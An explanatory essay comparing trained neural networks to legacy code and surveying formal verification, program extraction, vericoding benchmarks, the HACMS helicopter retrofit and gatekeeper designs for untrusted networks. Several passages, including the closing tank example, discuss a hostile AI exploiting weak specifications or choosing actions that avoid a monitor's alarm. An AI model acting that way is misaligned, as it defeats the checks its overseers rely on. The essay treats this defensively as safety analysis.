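# Trained Neural Networks as Unverifiable Legacy Code

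## Legacy code, formal proof and trained networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have formally verified chip designs, small operating system kernels and security software, but most programs in use have no such proof. Most are legacy code, which is software that people wrote without a formal specification or regard to proof.

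Computers also run trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an optimisation process rather than by a person. Such a network might be the extreme case of legacy code. If the comparison is right, decades of experience with old software should indicate how much can be proved about AI systems and when to stop trying.

### A short program and its proof

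Binary search looks for a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element and discarding the half where the value cannot be.

```
search(a, key):
    low  = 0
    high = length(a) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) / 2        # rounded down
        if a[mid] < key:        low  = mid + 1
        else if a[mid] > key:   high = mid - 1
        else:                   return mid
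    return "absent"
```

The program's specification takes a few lines. For every array in ascending order and every key, the program stops. If it returns a position, the element there equals the key, and if it returns "absent", no element equals the key.

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds throughout the program's execution. The invariant is that every position holding the key lies between `low` and `high`. This is true at the start because the range is the whole array. When `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, the ordering guarantees that everything before `mid` is smaller too, so moving `low` up to `mid + 1` discards no position that could hold the key. The same argument in reverse applies to moving `high` down. Each pass removes at least one position, so the loop must end, and if the range becomes empty, the key is not in the array.

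Tests cannot give this assurance. Each test runs the program on one array and one key, and there are more than 10^89 sorted arrays of just ten 32-bit numbers. The proof covers all of them because it uses only the order of the numbers, not their values.

Yet the program above has a bug. Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct, and tested it, in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that Bentley's program fails on very large arrays, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. The bug is in the line that computes `mid`. Bentley's reasoning holds for mathematical integers, but a Java integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1. With an array of roughly a billion elements, the sum `low + high` can exceed that limit and wrap round to a negative number, and the program crashes. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2`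 avoids the problem. Bloch's first repair for C relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader wrote in.

The faulty assumption, that machine numbers behave like mathematical ones, was part of what verification researchers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The Ethereum Foundation describes the promise of formal verification as reducing this base to a short list of components that people can examine closely.

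Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, give such a list for their proof about xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. The list contains the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a formal proof, and a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor with its memory and devices. They kept the compiler off the list by proving their theorem about the compiled bytes instead of the C source. Even so, the official processor model had a bug, which they found and fixed during the work.

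The specification also belongs in the trusted base, because a proof establishes only the theorem as written. The xv6 theorem states which console output is legal. If the user types `echo hello world`, the machine may print `hello world` or one of several listed errors. A machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on running the system and observing its output to rule that out.

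*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, gives some idea of where errors survive in practice. It describes tests of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Another AI agent tested the library in 105 million automated runs and found no memory error in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One crashed the part of the library that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. Like Bloch's bug, the runtime error was an integer overflow, in which adding 24 to an enormous array size produced a small number.

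### Why legacy code resists proof

Bentley had his specification before he started. With legacy code, someone has to write the specification afterwards, for a program whose programmers made no effort to avoid code that is hard to verify. Cok concludes in *Lessons from verifying legacy Java code for C++ specification & verification* that tools must therefore support most features of the language and handle programs of industrial size.

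Beckert, Bormer and Grahl (2016), in *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code*, worked on PikeOS, a commercial microkernel in C, and sElect, an electronic voting system in Java, both written by other people. Their first difficulty was finding out what the code was supposed to do. The PikeOS manual describes a call that changes a thread's priority and returns the previous one, but it doesn't mention that another thread can change the priority during the call, so the "previous" value may not be the one a reader expects. The source code contains this information only implicitly, and a verification engineer has to extract it and restate it as invariants. Bugs make this harder, because when a proof attempt fails, the engineer can't tell at first whether the code is wrong, the annotations are incomplete, or the proof search was poor.

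Some code also uses constructs that are hard to reason about. The voting system builds the election result as text and then converts it to bytes. Adding up votes is easy to specify, but the string handling made verification extremely difficult, even with a tool that supports reasoning about strings.

The lack of usable boundaries is the most important obstacle for the comparison with networks. To prove something about a large program, an engineer has to divide the proof, showing that each module meets a contract and then relying on that contract without looking inside the module. The PikeOS developers had deliberately kept individual functions simple so that the code would be easier to maintain and certify. But those functions all work on the same large data structures, so the contract for one depends on invariants that many others must preserve. A division that suits maintenance may therefore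 be of little help in a proof.

All this makes it expensive to retrofit an existing system with a specification and a proof. In the projects that Beckert and colleagues cite, the specification or proof text was between three and almost eleven times as long as the code. They grant that starting again can be cheaper when the owner wants everything proved, but think it is rarely the best option. New code has to match the old in speed and ease of maintenance, the team's knowledge of the old code loses its value, and a proof cannot simply replace the trust that users have built up over years. They wrote this a decade before AI agents produced lean-zip. The cost of rewriting has surely fallen since, but the point about trust still holds.

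### How a trained network comes to be

People choose a network's architecture, meaning the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and how the units connect. In a simple design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to the sum of the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A whole layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of constants and h the list of outputs.

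Nobody chooses the values in W and b. They typically start out random. The training program runs the network on an example with a known answer and measures the error, L. It then works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, often many times. For an image classifier an example is a picture with its label, and for a language model it is a stretch of text with the word that comes next. Developers hold back some examples to measure how well the finished network does on data it has not seen. But as a 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, explains, if few or no training examples resemble an input that turns up in use, the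 network's behaviour on that input is difficult or impossible to predict.

The code that trains and runs a network is short, and anyone can read it. In *Demystifying AI*, Julio walks through microgpt, a Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published it in February 2026. His *nanochat*, a complete chatbot with its training code and a web interface, has around 8,000 lines, not much more than the 6,657 lines of xv6. A proof that such a program multiplies its matrices correctly would apply equally to a network trained to give sound medical advice and to one trained to give dangerous advice, because the two differ only in their weights.

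### Early statements of the comparison

Concern about verifying neural networks is older than the current generation of AI. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) wrote that networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". They thought ordinary testing was good enough for most uses, but that flight controllers and nuclear reactor controllers needed checks as rigorous as those for conventional programs. Michael Ernst argued in a 2005 talk on verification for legacy programs that existing code needs proof too, and proposed inferring the missing specifications from the programs themselves.

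In 2016, a verification engineer writing on the blog Foretellix connected the two concerns, describing machine-learning systems as having "a resume but no spec", meaning a record of past performance but no statement of what they should do. The engineer suggested that explanations produced by the AI system might partly replace the missing source code for debugging and perhaps for some checking, but warned that these explanations might not reflect how the system made its decisions. Researchers had built a system that justified its identification of an albatross by the bird's hooked yellow beak and white belly, but they had trained the explaining part separately, on descriptions written by people, so the classifier might have been responding to the water in the background.

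Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* turned the comparison into a description of a new kind of programming, in which the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the compiled binary. Taken literally, this makes a proof about a network a proof about a binary. The xv6 theorem is also about a binary, but that binary was compiled from C code that people wrote, with named functions and a purpose for each, whereas a network's weights come from a mass of examples. Karpathy has since added, in a line O'Reilly quotes, that the older kind of software automates what people can specify and the newer kind automates what they can verify. "Verify" here means scoring an attempt automatically, which is much weaker than proof.

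### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Legacy code resists proof because it lacks a specification and because nobody designed it for proof.
2. A trained network lacks both to a greater degree.
3. So a trained network should resist proof more than legacy code does.

The second premise looks strong when it comes to specification. In his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Albarghouthi points to the decades of program verification that researchers can build on, but asks "but what exactly do we verify?" If a network outputs a steering angle, one can at least require the angle to stay within limits. If it decides whether a picture shows a pizza, it is hard to say what a safe answer would be. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) adds that a specification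 should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, and that in most cases those inputs have no precise mathematical definition. The PikeOS developers knew what their system call was for, even if they documented it badly, whereas people often train a network because nobody can write the rule down.

The Foretellix post had already noted that an opaque network cannot be verified module by module. *Software 2.0* lists as a benefit that developers can join two separately trained networks and train them further as one, so that each adapts to the other. This makes proof harder, because the further training can erode any boundary between the two.

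The step from the premises to the conclusion is less secure. It assumes that networks have no compensating advantages, and Karpathy's essay names several. A typical network consists almost entirely of two operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero. One pass through it takes a fixed amount of computation and a fixed amount of memory, so endless loops and memory leaks, which take real work to exclude in C, hardly arise. (A language model runs many passes to write one answer, so the length of the whole computation can still vary.)

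*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) offers a fairly literal test of the comparison, presenting a collection of networks converted into plain C for ordinary software verifiers to check. Earlier studies it cites found that such verifiers struggle with network code and sometimes return wrong results, as the argument predicts. But the paper also reports that tools built specially for networks scale considerably further. They do so by treating the arithmetic as infinitely precise, a more elaborate form of the assumption that invalidated Bentley's proof.

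### Four views and three questions

People who accept much of this argument still disagree about what to do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using networks to discover algorithms and then deploying ordinary programs that carry proofs, because they consider the networks "far too messy" to verify. Others would verify the system around the network instead, such as a checker that blocks any action not shown to be safe. Cordeiro and colleagues, among others, work on proving properties of the network itself, for example that small changes to an input cannot change the output by much. Advocates of auditing would test the finished model, inspect its internals and review records, and accept evidence without proof.

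These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the labour of writing proofs was the only obstacle to verification. That labour made the verified seL4 kernel so costly, and AI agents have now largely taken it over for xv6. The second is whether anyone can state precisely what an existing system ought to do. The third is whether a trained network has internal parts distinct enough to be used in a proof or a repair.

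## The case for replacing trained networks with verified programs

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro base their proposal on the observation that a neural network's advantage over ordinary software ends with training. Training can improve a network in small steps because the error changes smoothly with the weights. This doesn't work for a Python program, because changing one character usually breaks it, and a search for a good program has to choose among exponentially many candidates. Once trained, however, a network is just one way to organise a large parallel computation, and ordinary software can run on the same kind of hardware. If someone could rewrite what the network has learned as a conventional program, it might run just as fast, and people could verify it.

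Proponents want proof because they expect an adversary, either the AI system itself or someone using it, to find any flaw that testing misses. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof of any statement that follows logically from a set of axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This argument is correct but of little practical help, because the shortest proof of a true property might be too long for anyone to find or store, and a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

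### Running only code that carries its proof

The first step is discovery, where machine learning already beats hand-written code at tasks such as translation and image generation. People then specify what the new program must do, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. Next, AI writes the program and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is often better to create the two together than to add a proof to existing code. The engineers who worked on PikeOS had to work with its existing functions, whereas an AI system that is still writing the code can change a function that turns out to be hard to prove.

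Finally, hardware and operating systems would run only programs that come with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this rule first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

The technique behind this is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Suppose the owner of a machine will run a stranger's program as long as it never reads outside an array. For the binary search program above, the owner's software works out the conditions this rule imposes, such as `mid` being at least 0 and less than the array's length whenever the program reads `a[mid]`. The stranger has to attach a proof of these conditions, which the owner's software checks before running the program. If somebody tampers with the program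 on the way, the software works out the conditions from the altered version, so either the old proof fails or the altered program still obeys the rule. A checker that modelled 32-bit integers would have rejected Bentley's version, because no proof exists that `low + high` stays within range.

The owner doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof, because a program can check it. Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the checker only has to go through the steps in order. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the formal language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

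Finding the proof is much harder. If every symbol offered just two choices, there would be 2^(2n) candidate proofs of length 2n, or about a trillion for n = 20. Guessing a useful halfway point splits the search into two proofs of length n, with 2^n + 2^n candidates, or about two million. An AI system that guesses well can therefore find proofs that blind search never would. Even a system built to deceive cannot get a correct checker to accept a false theorem, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker.

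### Extracting a program from the weights

Software can extract the program from a trained network by working out what algorithm the network uses, or a capable model can write the program from scratch. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented extraction as the fallback for when AI is not yet powerful enough to write the program. His example was a network that had learned to add binary numbers.

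Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, published the method, which they call MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)  and  y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the current item, h_i is the hidden state, y_i is the output, and f and g are small networks. MIPS looks for the smallest network of this kind that gets every test example right, then simplifies its weights. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, because one can stretch or rotate the hidden state and reverse the change wherever the network uses it. MIPS therefore picks a simple set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

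It then turns the network into a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states. A hidden state could in principle take any value. But when Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states of the adding network, they found four tight clusters, enough to store two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. In other networks the clusters are evenly spaced and stand for whole numbers. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. A table can now list the next state and the output for every state and input, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce it. With its variables renamed, the program for addition comes out as follows:

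```
def add(s, t):                  # lowest digit first
    carry = 0
    total = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]        # ^ is exclusive or
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        total.append(digit)
    return total
```

This is the method children learn at school, and the network had found it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues translated the program into Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and proved it correct after adding annotations by hand. Tegmark said in the talk that the proof covers any numbers, but the published version covers only ten-digit binary inputs. The work demonstrated the whole path from examples to a verified program, but this problem didn't need a proof, because there are only about a million pairs of such inputs and all of them could be tested.

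MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer a program from examples, solved 30 and missed 13 that MIPS solved. All the tasks were short operations on lists of numbers or bits, and Michaud and colleagues had dropped any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS still failed to extract programs for finding the largest number so far or checking whether brackets balance. In some failures, noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to find.

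Later work studies transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer", a version constrained to make this possible. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers of a standard design in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption about one type of layer, an exact translation into a programming language always exists, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore removed every part they could without changing the network's answers much, and accepted the result if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

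The extraction often produced a short program when the network could handle longer inputs than those in its training data, as in copying a string or checking nested brackets. It failed when the network could not handle longer inputs. This suggests that a compact program exists when a network has learned a general rule, and perhaps only then.

A program that is a 90% match for the original network would be useless for proving anything about that network. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need a closer match, because they would run the program in the network's place. The program only has to meet its specification, so any mismatch with the network reduces its ability without making it less safe.

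### Asking a model to write the program

In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark named the other route "vericoding": a person writes a formal specification, and AI returns both a program and a proof. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in plain English and accept code that may have bugs.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust) leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean needs more of it spelled out. One task is again to add two binary numbers. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. It sets no limit on the inputs' length, so a solution proves more than the Dafny proof of the MIPS program did.

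The nine models tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications of classical algorithms in all three languages, and Dafny was still the easiest, so differences between the tasks don't explain the whole gap.

AI models' success rates in Lean have risen very quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 completed proofs for only 4.9% of the 189 tasks in VERINA, an earlier Lean benchmark. In an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean specifications that include those 189. With five attempts and no reasoning beforehand, the model solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason, build on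 its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. On arithmetic with very large numbers, the group that includes the addition task, its success rate rose from 19.4% within ten calls to 87.1% within fifty.

Yao concludes that the benchmark is nearly exhausted, and GPT-5.4 was not OpenAI's strongest model at the time. However, the 95% covers only part of the Lean collection, because Yao left out the groups whose specifications came from informal documentation, Python code or, in part, scraped code. Some of the tasks may also have been included in the model's later training. The programs are short, typically under 100 lines, although the lean-zip library shows that agents can now write much longer ones. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark for whole verified repositories.

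A bigger gap in the evidence is that these tasks mostly call for algorithms people already know, which a model could have learned from textbooks and existing code. Tegmark and Omohundro want programs that capture what a network has learned that people don't already know, and they concede that this may be much harder. A human brain is a black box too, yet scientists can express some of what they know in symbols and pass it on. No other species does this well, so a system might need human-level intelligence or more before it could turn all its knowledge into code. They note that it may be too late for the method to help by then.

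### Abilities that may have no compact program

The main objection is that for some abilities, such as holding an open conversation, there may be no suitable program to extract or write. A language model may converse by drawing on billions of small regularities about words, people and the world that can't be described much more briefly. A program that reproduced them all could be as long as the network and just as hard to reason about.

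Developers might still be able to prove things about a very long program if it divided cleanly into parts. Tegmark suggested one such division in his 2023 talk. He expects that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, so developers could move the facts into a database and prove things about the much smaller algorithm that remains. This could work for the capitals of countries, but it is harder to see how it would work for noticing that a question is sarcastic, which can't be looked up and which nobody knows how to write as a rule. Even with a proof about the algorithm, the answers it builds from the database could be false or harmful.

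In an experiment from November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues asked AI models to write the weights of small networks directly, without any training (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). One network was for a miniature version of Breakout, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. A few rules are enough to play it well. Networks written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs, and an ordinary Python program written by Claude Opus 5 scored 580. Goworek and colleagues cite a score of 679 for a carefully trained network from Kong and colleagues, whose scoring may have differed. So for Breakout, a readable program gets fairly close to a trained network.

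Astra's networks recognised only 50% of handwritten digits on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and a network of the same size, trained on 60,000 images, reached 97%. This was a partial test of the objection, because Astra had to write weights instead of a program and could not look at the images. A program written with the images at hand would surely do better. Still, the accuracy beyond the 82% that a simple program reaches seems to depend on details that are much harder to state as rules.

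In the later talk, Tegmark answers by conjecturing that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He says that cats can't code at all and people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, so systems approaching superintelligence should be very good at exporting their knowledge as verified programs.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of its knowledge any network can express as programs. Goworek and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this share is growing. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly failed to write good programs for their games, but its successors succeeded by July 2026. However, newer models also know more, so they could write far more programs even if the share of their knowledge that they can express stayed the same or fell.

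In the same experiments, two models independently translated Astra's Breakout network into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. However, a model had written that network according to a plan, and only 4% of its weights were nonzero, whereas a trained network uses nearly all of its weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, since later models may do better, but it means we can infer little about trained networks from the Breakout translation.

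Tegmark also argues by analogy that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code it up and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. This is persuasive for rockets, because the physics is known and engineers can specify what counts as arriving safely. It is doubtful that anyone could write either the program or a full specification for a conversational assistant. Developers would then have to give up much of the assistant's ability or keep the network behind a gatekeeper that blocks any action without a proof of safety, an option Tegmark and Omohundro also allow.

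### Trusting the author of the specification

Even when a program comes with a proof, people still have to trust whoever wrote the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. Where the Dafny specifications were weak, the models gave trivial solutions, and the checker rightly accepted them.

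Weak specifications are more dangerous when the programmer is an untrusted AI. A human programmer who finds a gap in the instructions will usually guess what the client wanted. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept does not do this, and a hostile one could look for gaps on purpose. Using AI to write the specification as well would put the untrusted system back into the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore leave this step to humans, but they allow AI to help, which brings back some of the risk.

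They also suggest starting with properties that are easy to state. We can require that nobody access a computer without valid credentials long before anyone knows how to formalise "don't harm humans". That seems sensible, and such proofs could prevent many attacks. But even this requirement has a gap, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

A person could also deliberately write a harmful specification, and the proof would then guarantee that the program does what the attacker wants. The proposal therefore depends on hardware that enforces its own rules, whatever the program's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard for these rules, legally binding like drug regulation, with formal procedures, such as votes, for changing them. Every maker of sufficiently powerful chips would have to comply, because a single large supplier outside the agreement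 would let people keep running unproved networks.

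## The case for leaving the network unproved and verifying the system around it

Engineers can leave a network unproved and still prove things about the system around it. If the network can act only through a small program, a proof about that program may rule out the worst outcomes however badly the network behaves, and nobody has to rewrite or understand the network. In a well-documented precedent from ordinary software, engineers contained a helicopter's old, unverified programs instead of verifying or replacing all of them.

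### Retrofitting a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to make vehicles resistant to hacking. Its test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, and gave them the source code and all the documentation. They also sat in on design meetings (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team compromised the original helicopter software in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

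The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and gives the flight computer its orders. The mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux as a single application, so a flaw in the camera code could expose everything else. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe the retrofit, in simplified form, as four steps:

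1. Boeing's engineers put the whole application, Linux included, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. This added no security by itself, because all the code was still in one compartment.
2. They split the application into several partitions and opened only the communication channels that the parts needed.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, as small programs that run directly on the kernel. For these they used Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, flaws and all.
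4. They worked out what an attacker who controlled each part could do to the others.

The fourth step depends on how seL4 controls access. A program can use a piece of memory or a channel only if it holds a capability, a kernel-managed token that identifies the object and its permitted uses. The seL4 proofs show that no program running in a partition, even a hostile one, can gain more access than the initial configuration allows or change data it has no permission to change. The camera partition had a channel for sending messages to the mission software but no access to that software's memory. An attacker who took over the camera could therefore do nothing worse than send false data, provided the mission software checked what it received.

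For the second round of tests, DARPA gave the Red Team administrator access to the camera's partition, where they could run any code they liked. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that after six weeks the attackers had neither broken out of the partition nor disrupted the operation of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked the quadcopter from its camera partition during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer, and the safety pilot on board did not touch the controls.

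### What the engineers proved

Only parts of the helicopter have been verified. The strongest theorems show that the kernel's code meets its specification and that the kernel keeps partitions apart. Klein and colleagues also proved that a detailed model of the start-up program creates the partitions the design calls for, but this proof does not cover the program's code. Ivory guarantees that the software has no memory errors, but not that it computes the right answer.

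Much of the rest was unproved. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final system was also unverified. The engineers assumed the hardware worked and the encryption was strong, and left radio jamming out of scope. Klein and colleagues say the link between their theorems and the security of the whole aircraft is informal.

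The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the programme with an unprecedented level of security against many kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft violated its geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep a vehicle inside a set area. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. But they found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components. The theorems held, and some of the remaining failures came from specifications and physical models that didn't match what people wanted or how the vehicle behaved.

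Fisher and colleagues drew two lessons relevant to the comparison with networks. One is to avoid verifying existing code, for the reasons that made verifying PikeOS so difficult. The other is that most code doesn't need verifying if something verified can contain it. The method is still in use. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 with its own mission software for aircraft.

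### From partitions to gatekeepers

A neural network could run in the camera's partition as easily as the camera software did, since the kernel's proofs don't depend on what runs there. But the helicopter could fly without its camera software, whereas a network that decides where to fly is useless if it is cut off from the controls, so something has to check each of its commands. The geofence was a simple check of this kind.

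Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the idea into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, as well as the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters to safety and, where feasible, should allow for a wider range of outcomes than can really occur.
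- The safety specification says which of those effects are acceptable. Ideally, the level of risk it permits comes from collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Without a world model, a specification can only restrict outputs. It can require that a valve never open beyond a certain point, but not that the tank never overflow, because overflowing depends on what the water does next.

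A gatekeeper applies these checks while the system runs. The network outputs an action, and the verifier uses the world model to determine what could follow. If the possible outcomes meet the specification, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the gatekeeper blocks it and a verified fallback takes over. The fallback is necessary because switching off many systems, such as the controller of a moving car, would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor whether events still fit the world model, and could let an approval expire after a fixed time.

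Each component can be weak or strong, and they rank the options on numbered scales:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
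| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |

At level 5, the top of the world-model scale, there is no model at all because the specification covers every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. But a high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another, so even a flawless proof about an unaudited simulator is little evidence about the world.

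This approach lets developers leave the network unchanged. The guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model, so it holds even if nobody can interpret the network or knows how it was trained. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach may also be easier than analyzing the network's internals, because the world is sometimes simpler than a policy for acting in it, though they accept that this varies by domain. For example, a network that plays chess well may have millions of weights, but a gatekeeper that blocks illegal moves needs only the rules, which fit on a page.

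### A tank with an unproved controller

Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a tank. Every ten seconds it adds between 0 and 8 cm of water. It may have learned to predict demand and to pump when electricity is cheap, but nobody has proved anything about it. The specification requires the water level to stay between 10 cm, below which the outlet pump runs dry, and 100 cm, where the tank overflows.

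The world model is one equation with two ranges. If L is the level, u the inflow and d the amount people draw off, then after each step

L′ = L + u − d, with d between 0 and 5 cm,

and the sensor's reading is within 1 cm of the true level. The gatekeeper and the fallback are a few lines of ordinary code:

```
u = network(reading, forecast)
if (0 <= u <= 8
        and reading + 1 + u <= 100         # nobody draws water
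        and reading - 1 + u - 5 >= 10):    # everybody does
    set_inflow(u)
elif reading >= 55:
    set_inflow(0)                          # fallback: close the valve
else:
    set_inflow(8)                          # fallback: open it fully
```

At a reading of 95, the gatekeeper allows an inflow of 3 because the level can reach 99 at most. An inflow of 6 could take the level to 102, so the gatekeeper blocks it and closes the valve. At a reading of 13, an inflow of 2 could leave only 9 cm in the tank, so the fallback opens the valve fully, and the level ends up between 15 and 22 cm.

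Like the proof of binary search, this proof uses an invariant, which is that the level is always between 10 and 100. Suppose this holds at the start of a step. If the action passes the check, the level stays in range, because the check covers the worst case in both directions. If the fallback closes the valve, the level cannot rise, and since it was at least 54, it cannot fall below 49. If the fallback opens the valve, the level rises by at least 3 and ends below 64. So the invariant holds after every step, whatever the network does. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it cannot be broken by training on bad data, an input unlike anything in the training set, or a deliberate attempt to flood the building.

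The guarantee can fail if the real tank differs from the model. Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 when the true level is 60 and nobody is drawing water. The network outputs 8 at each step, the check passes every time, and the tank overflows within a minute. A burst pipe that drains 9 cm per step empties the tank even with the valve fully open. If the valve leaks when closed, the fallback itself can cause a flood. The proof also assumes that the network can reach the valve only through the check, which a kernel like seL4 could enforce.

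A monitor catches some of these faults. With an inflow of 8, the level must rise by at least 3, so two successive readings must differ by at least 1 even with the sensor error. A frozen reading contradicts the model, and the monitor can raise an alarm after one step. With an inflow of 4, demand might roughly balance the inflow, so a frozen reading is consistent with the model. The monitor raises no alarm, and the tank overflows in under two minutes. A hostile network that detected the fault could choose 4 to avoid the alarm. The alarm is also of limited use if the fallback relies on the same broken sensor, so a real design would need an independent sensor, such as a float switch.

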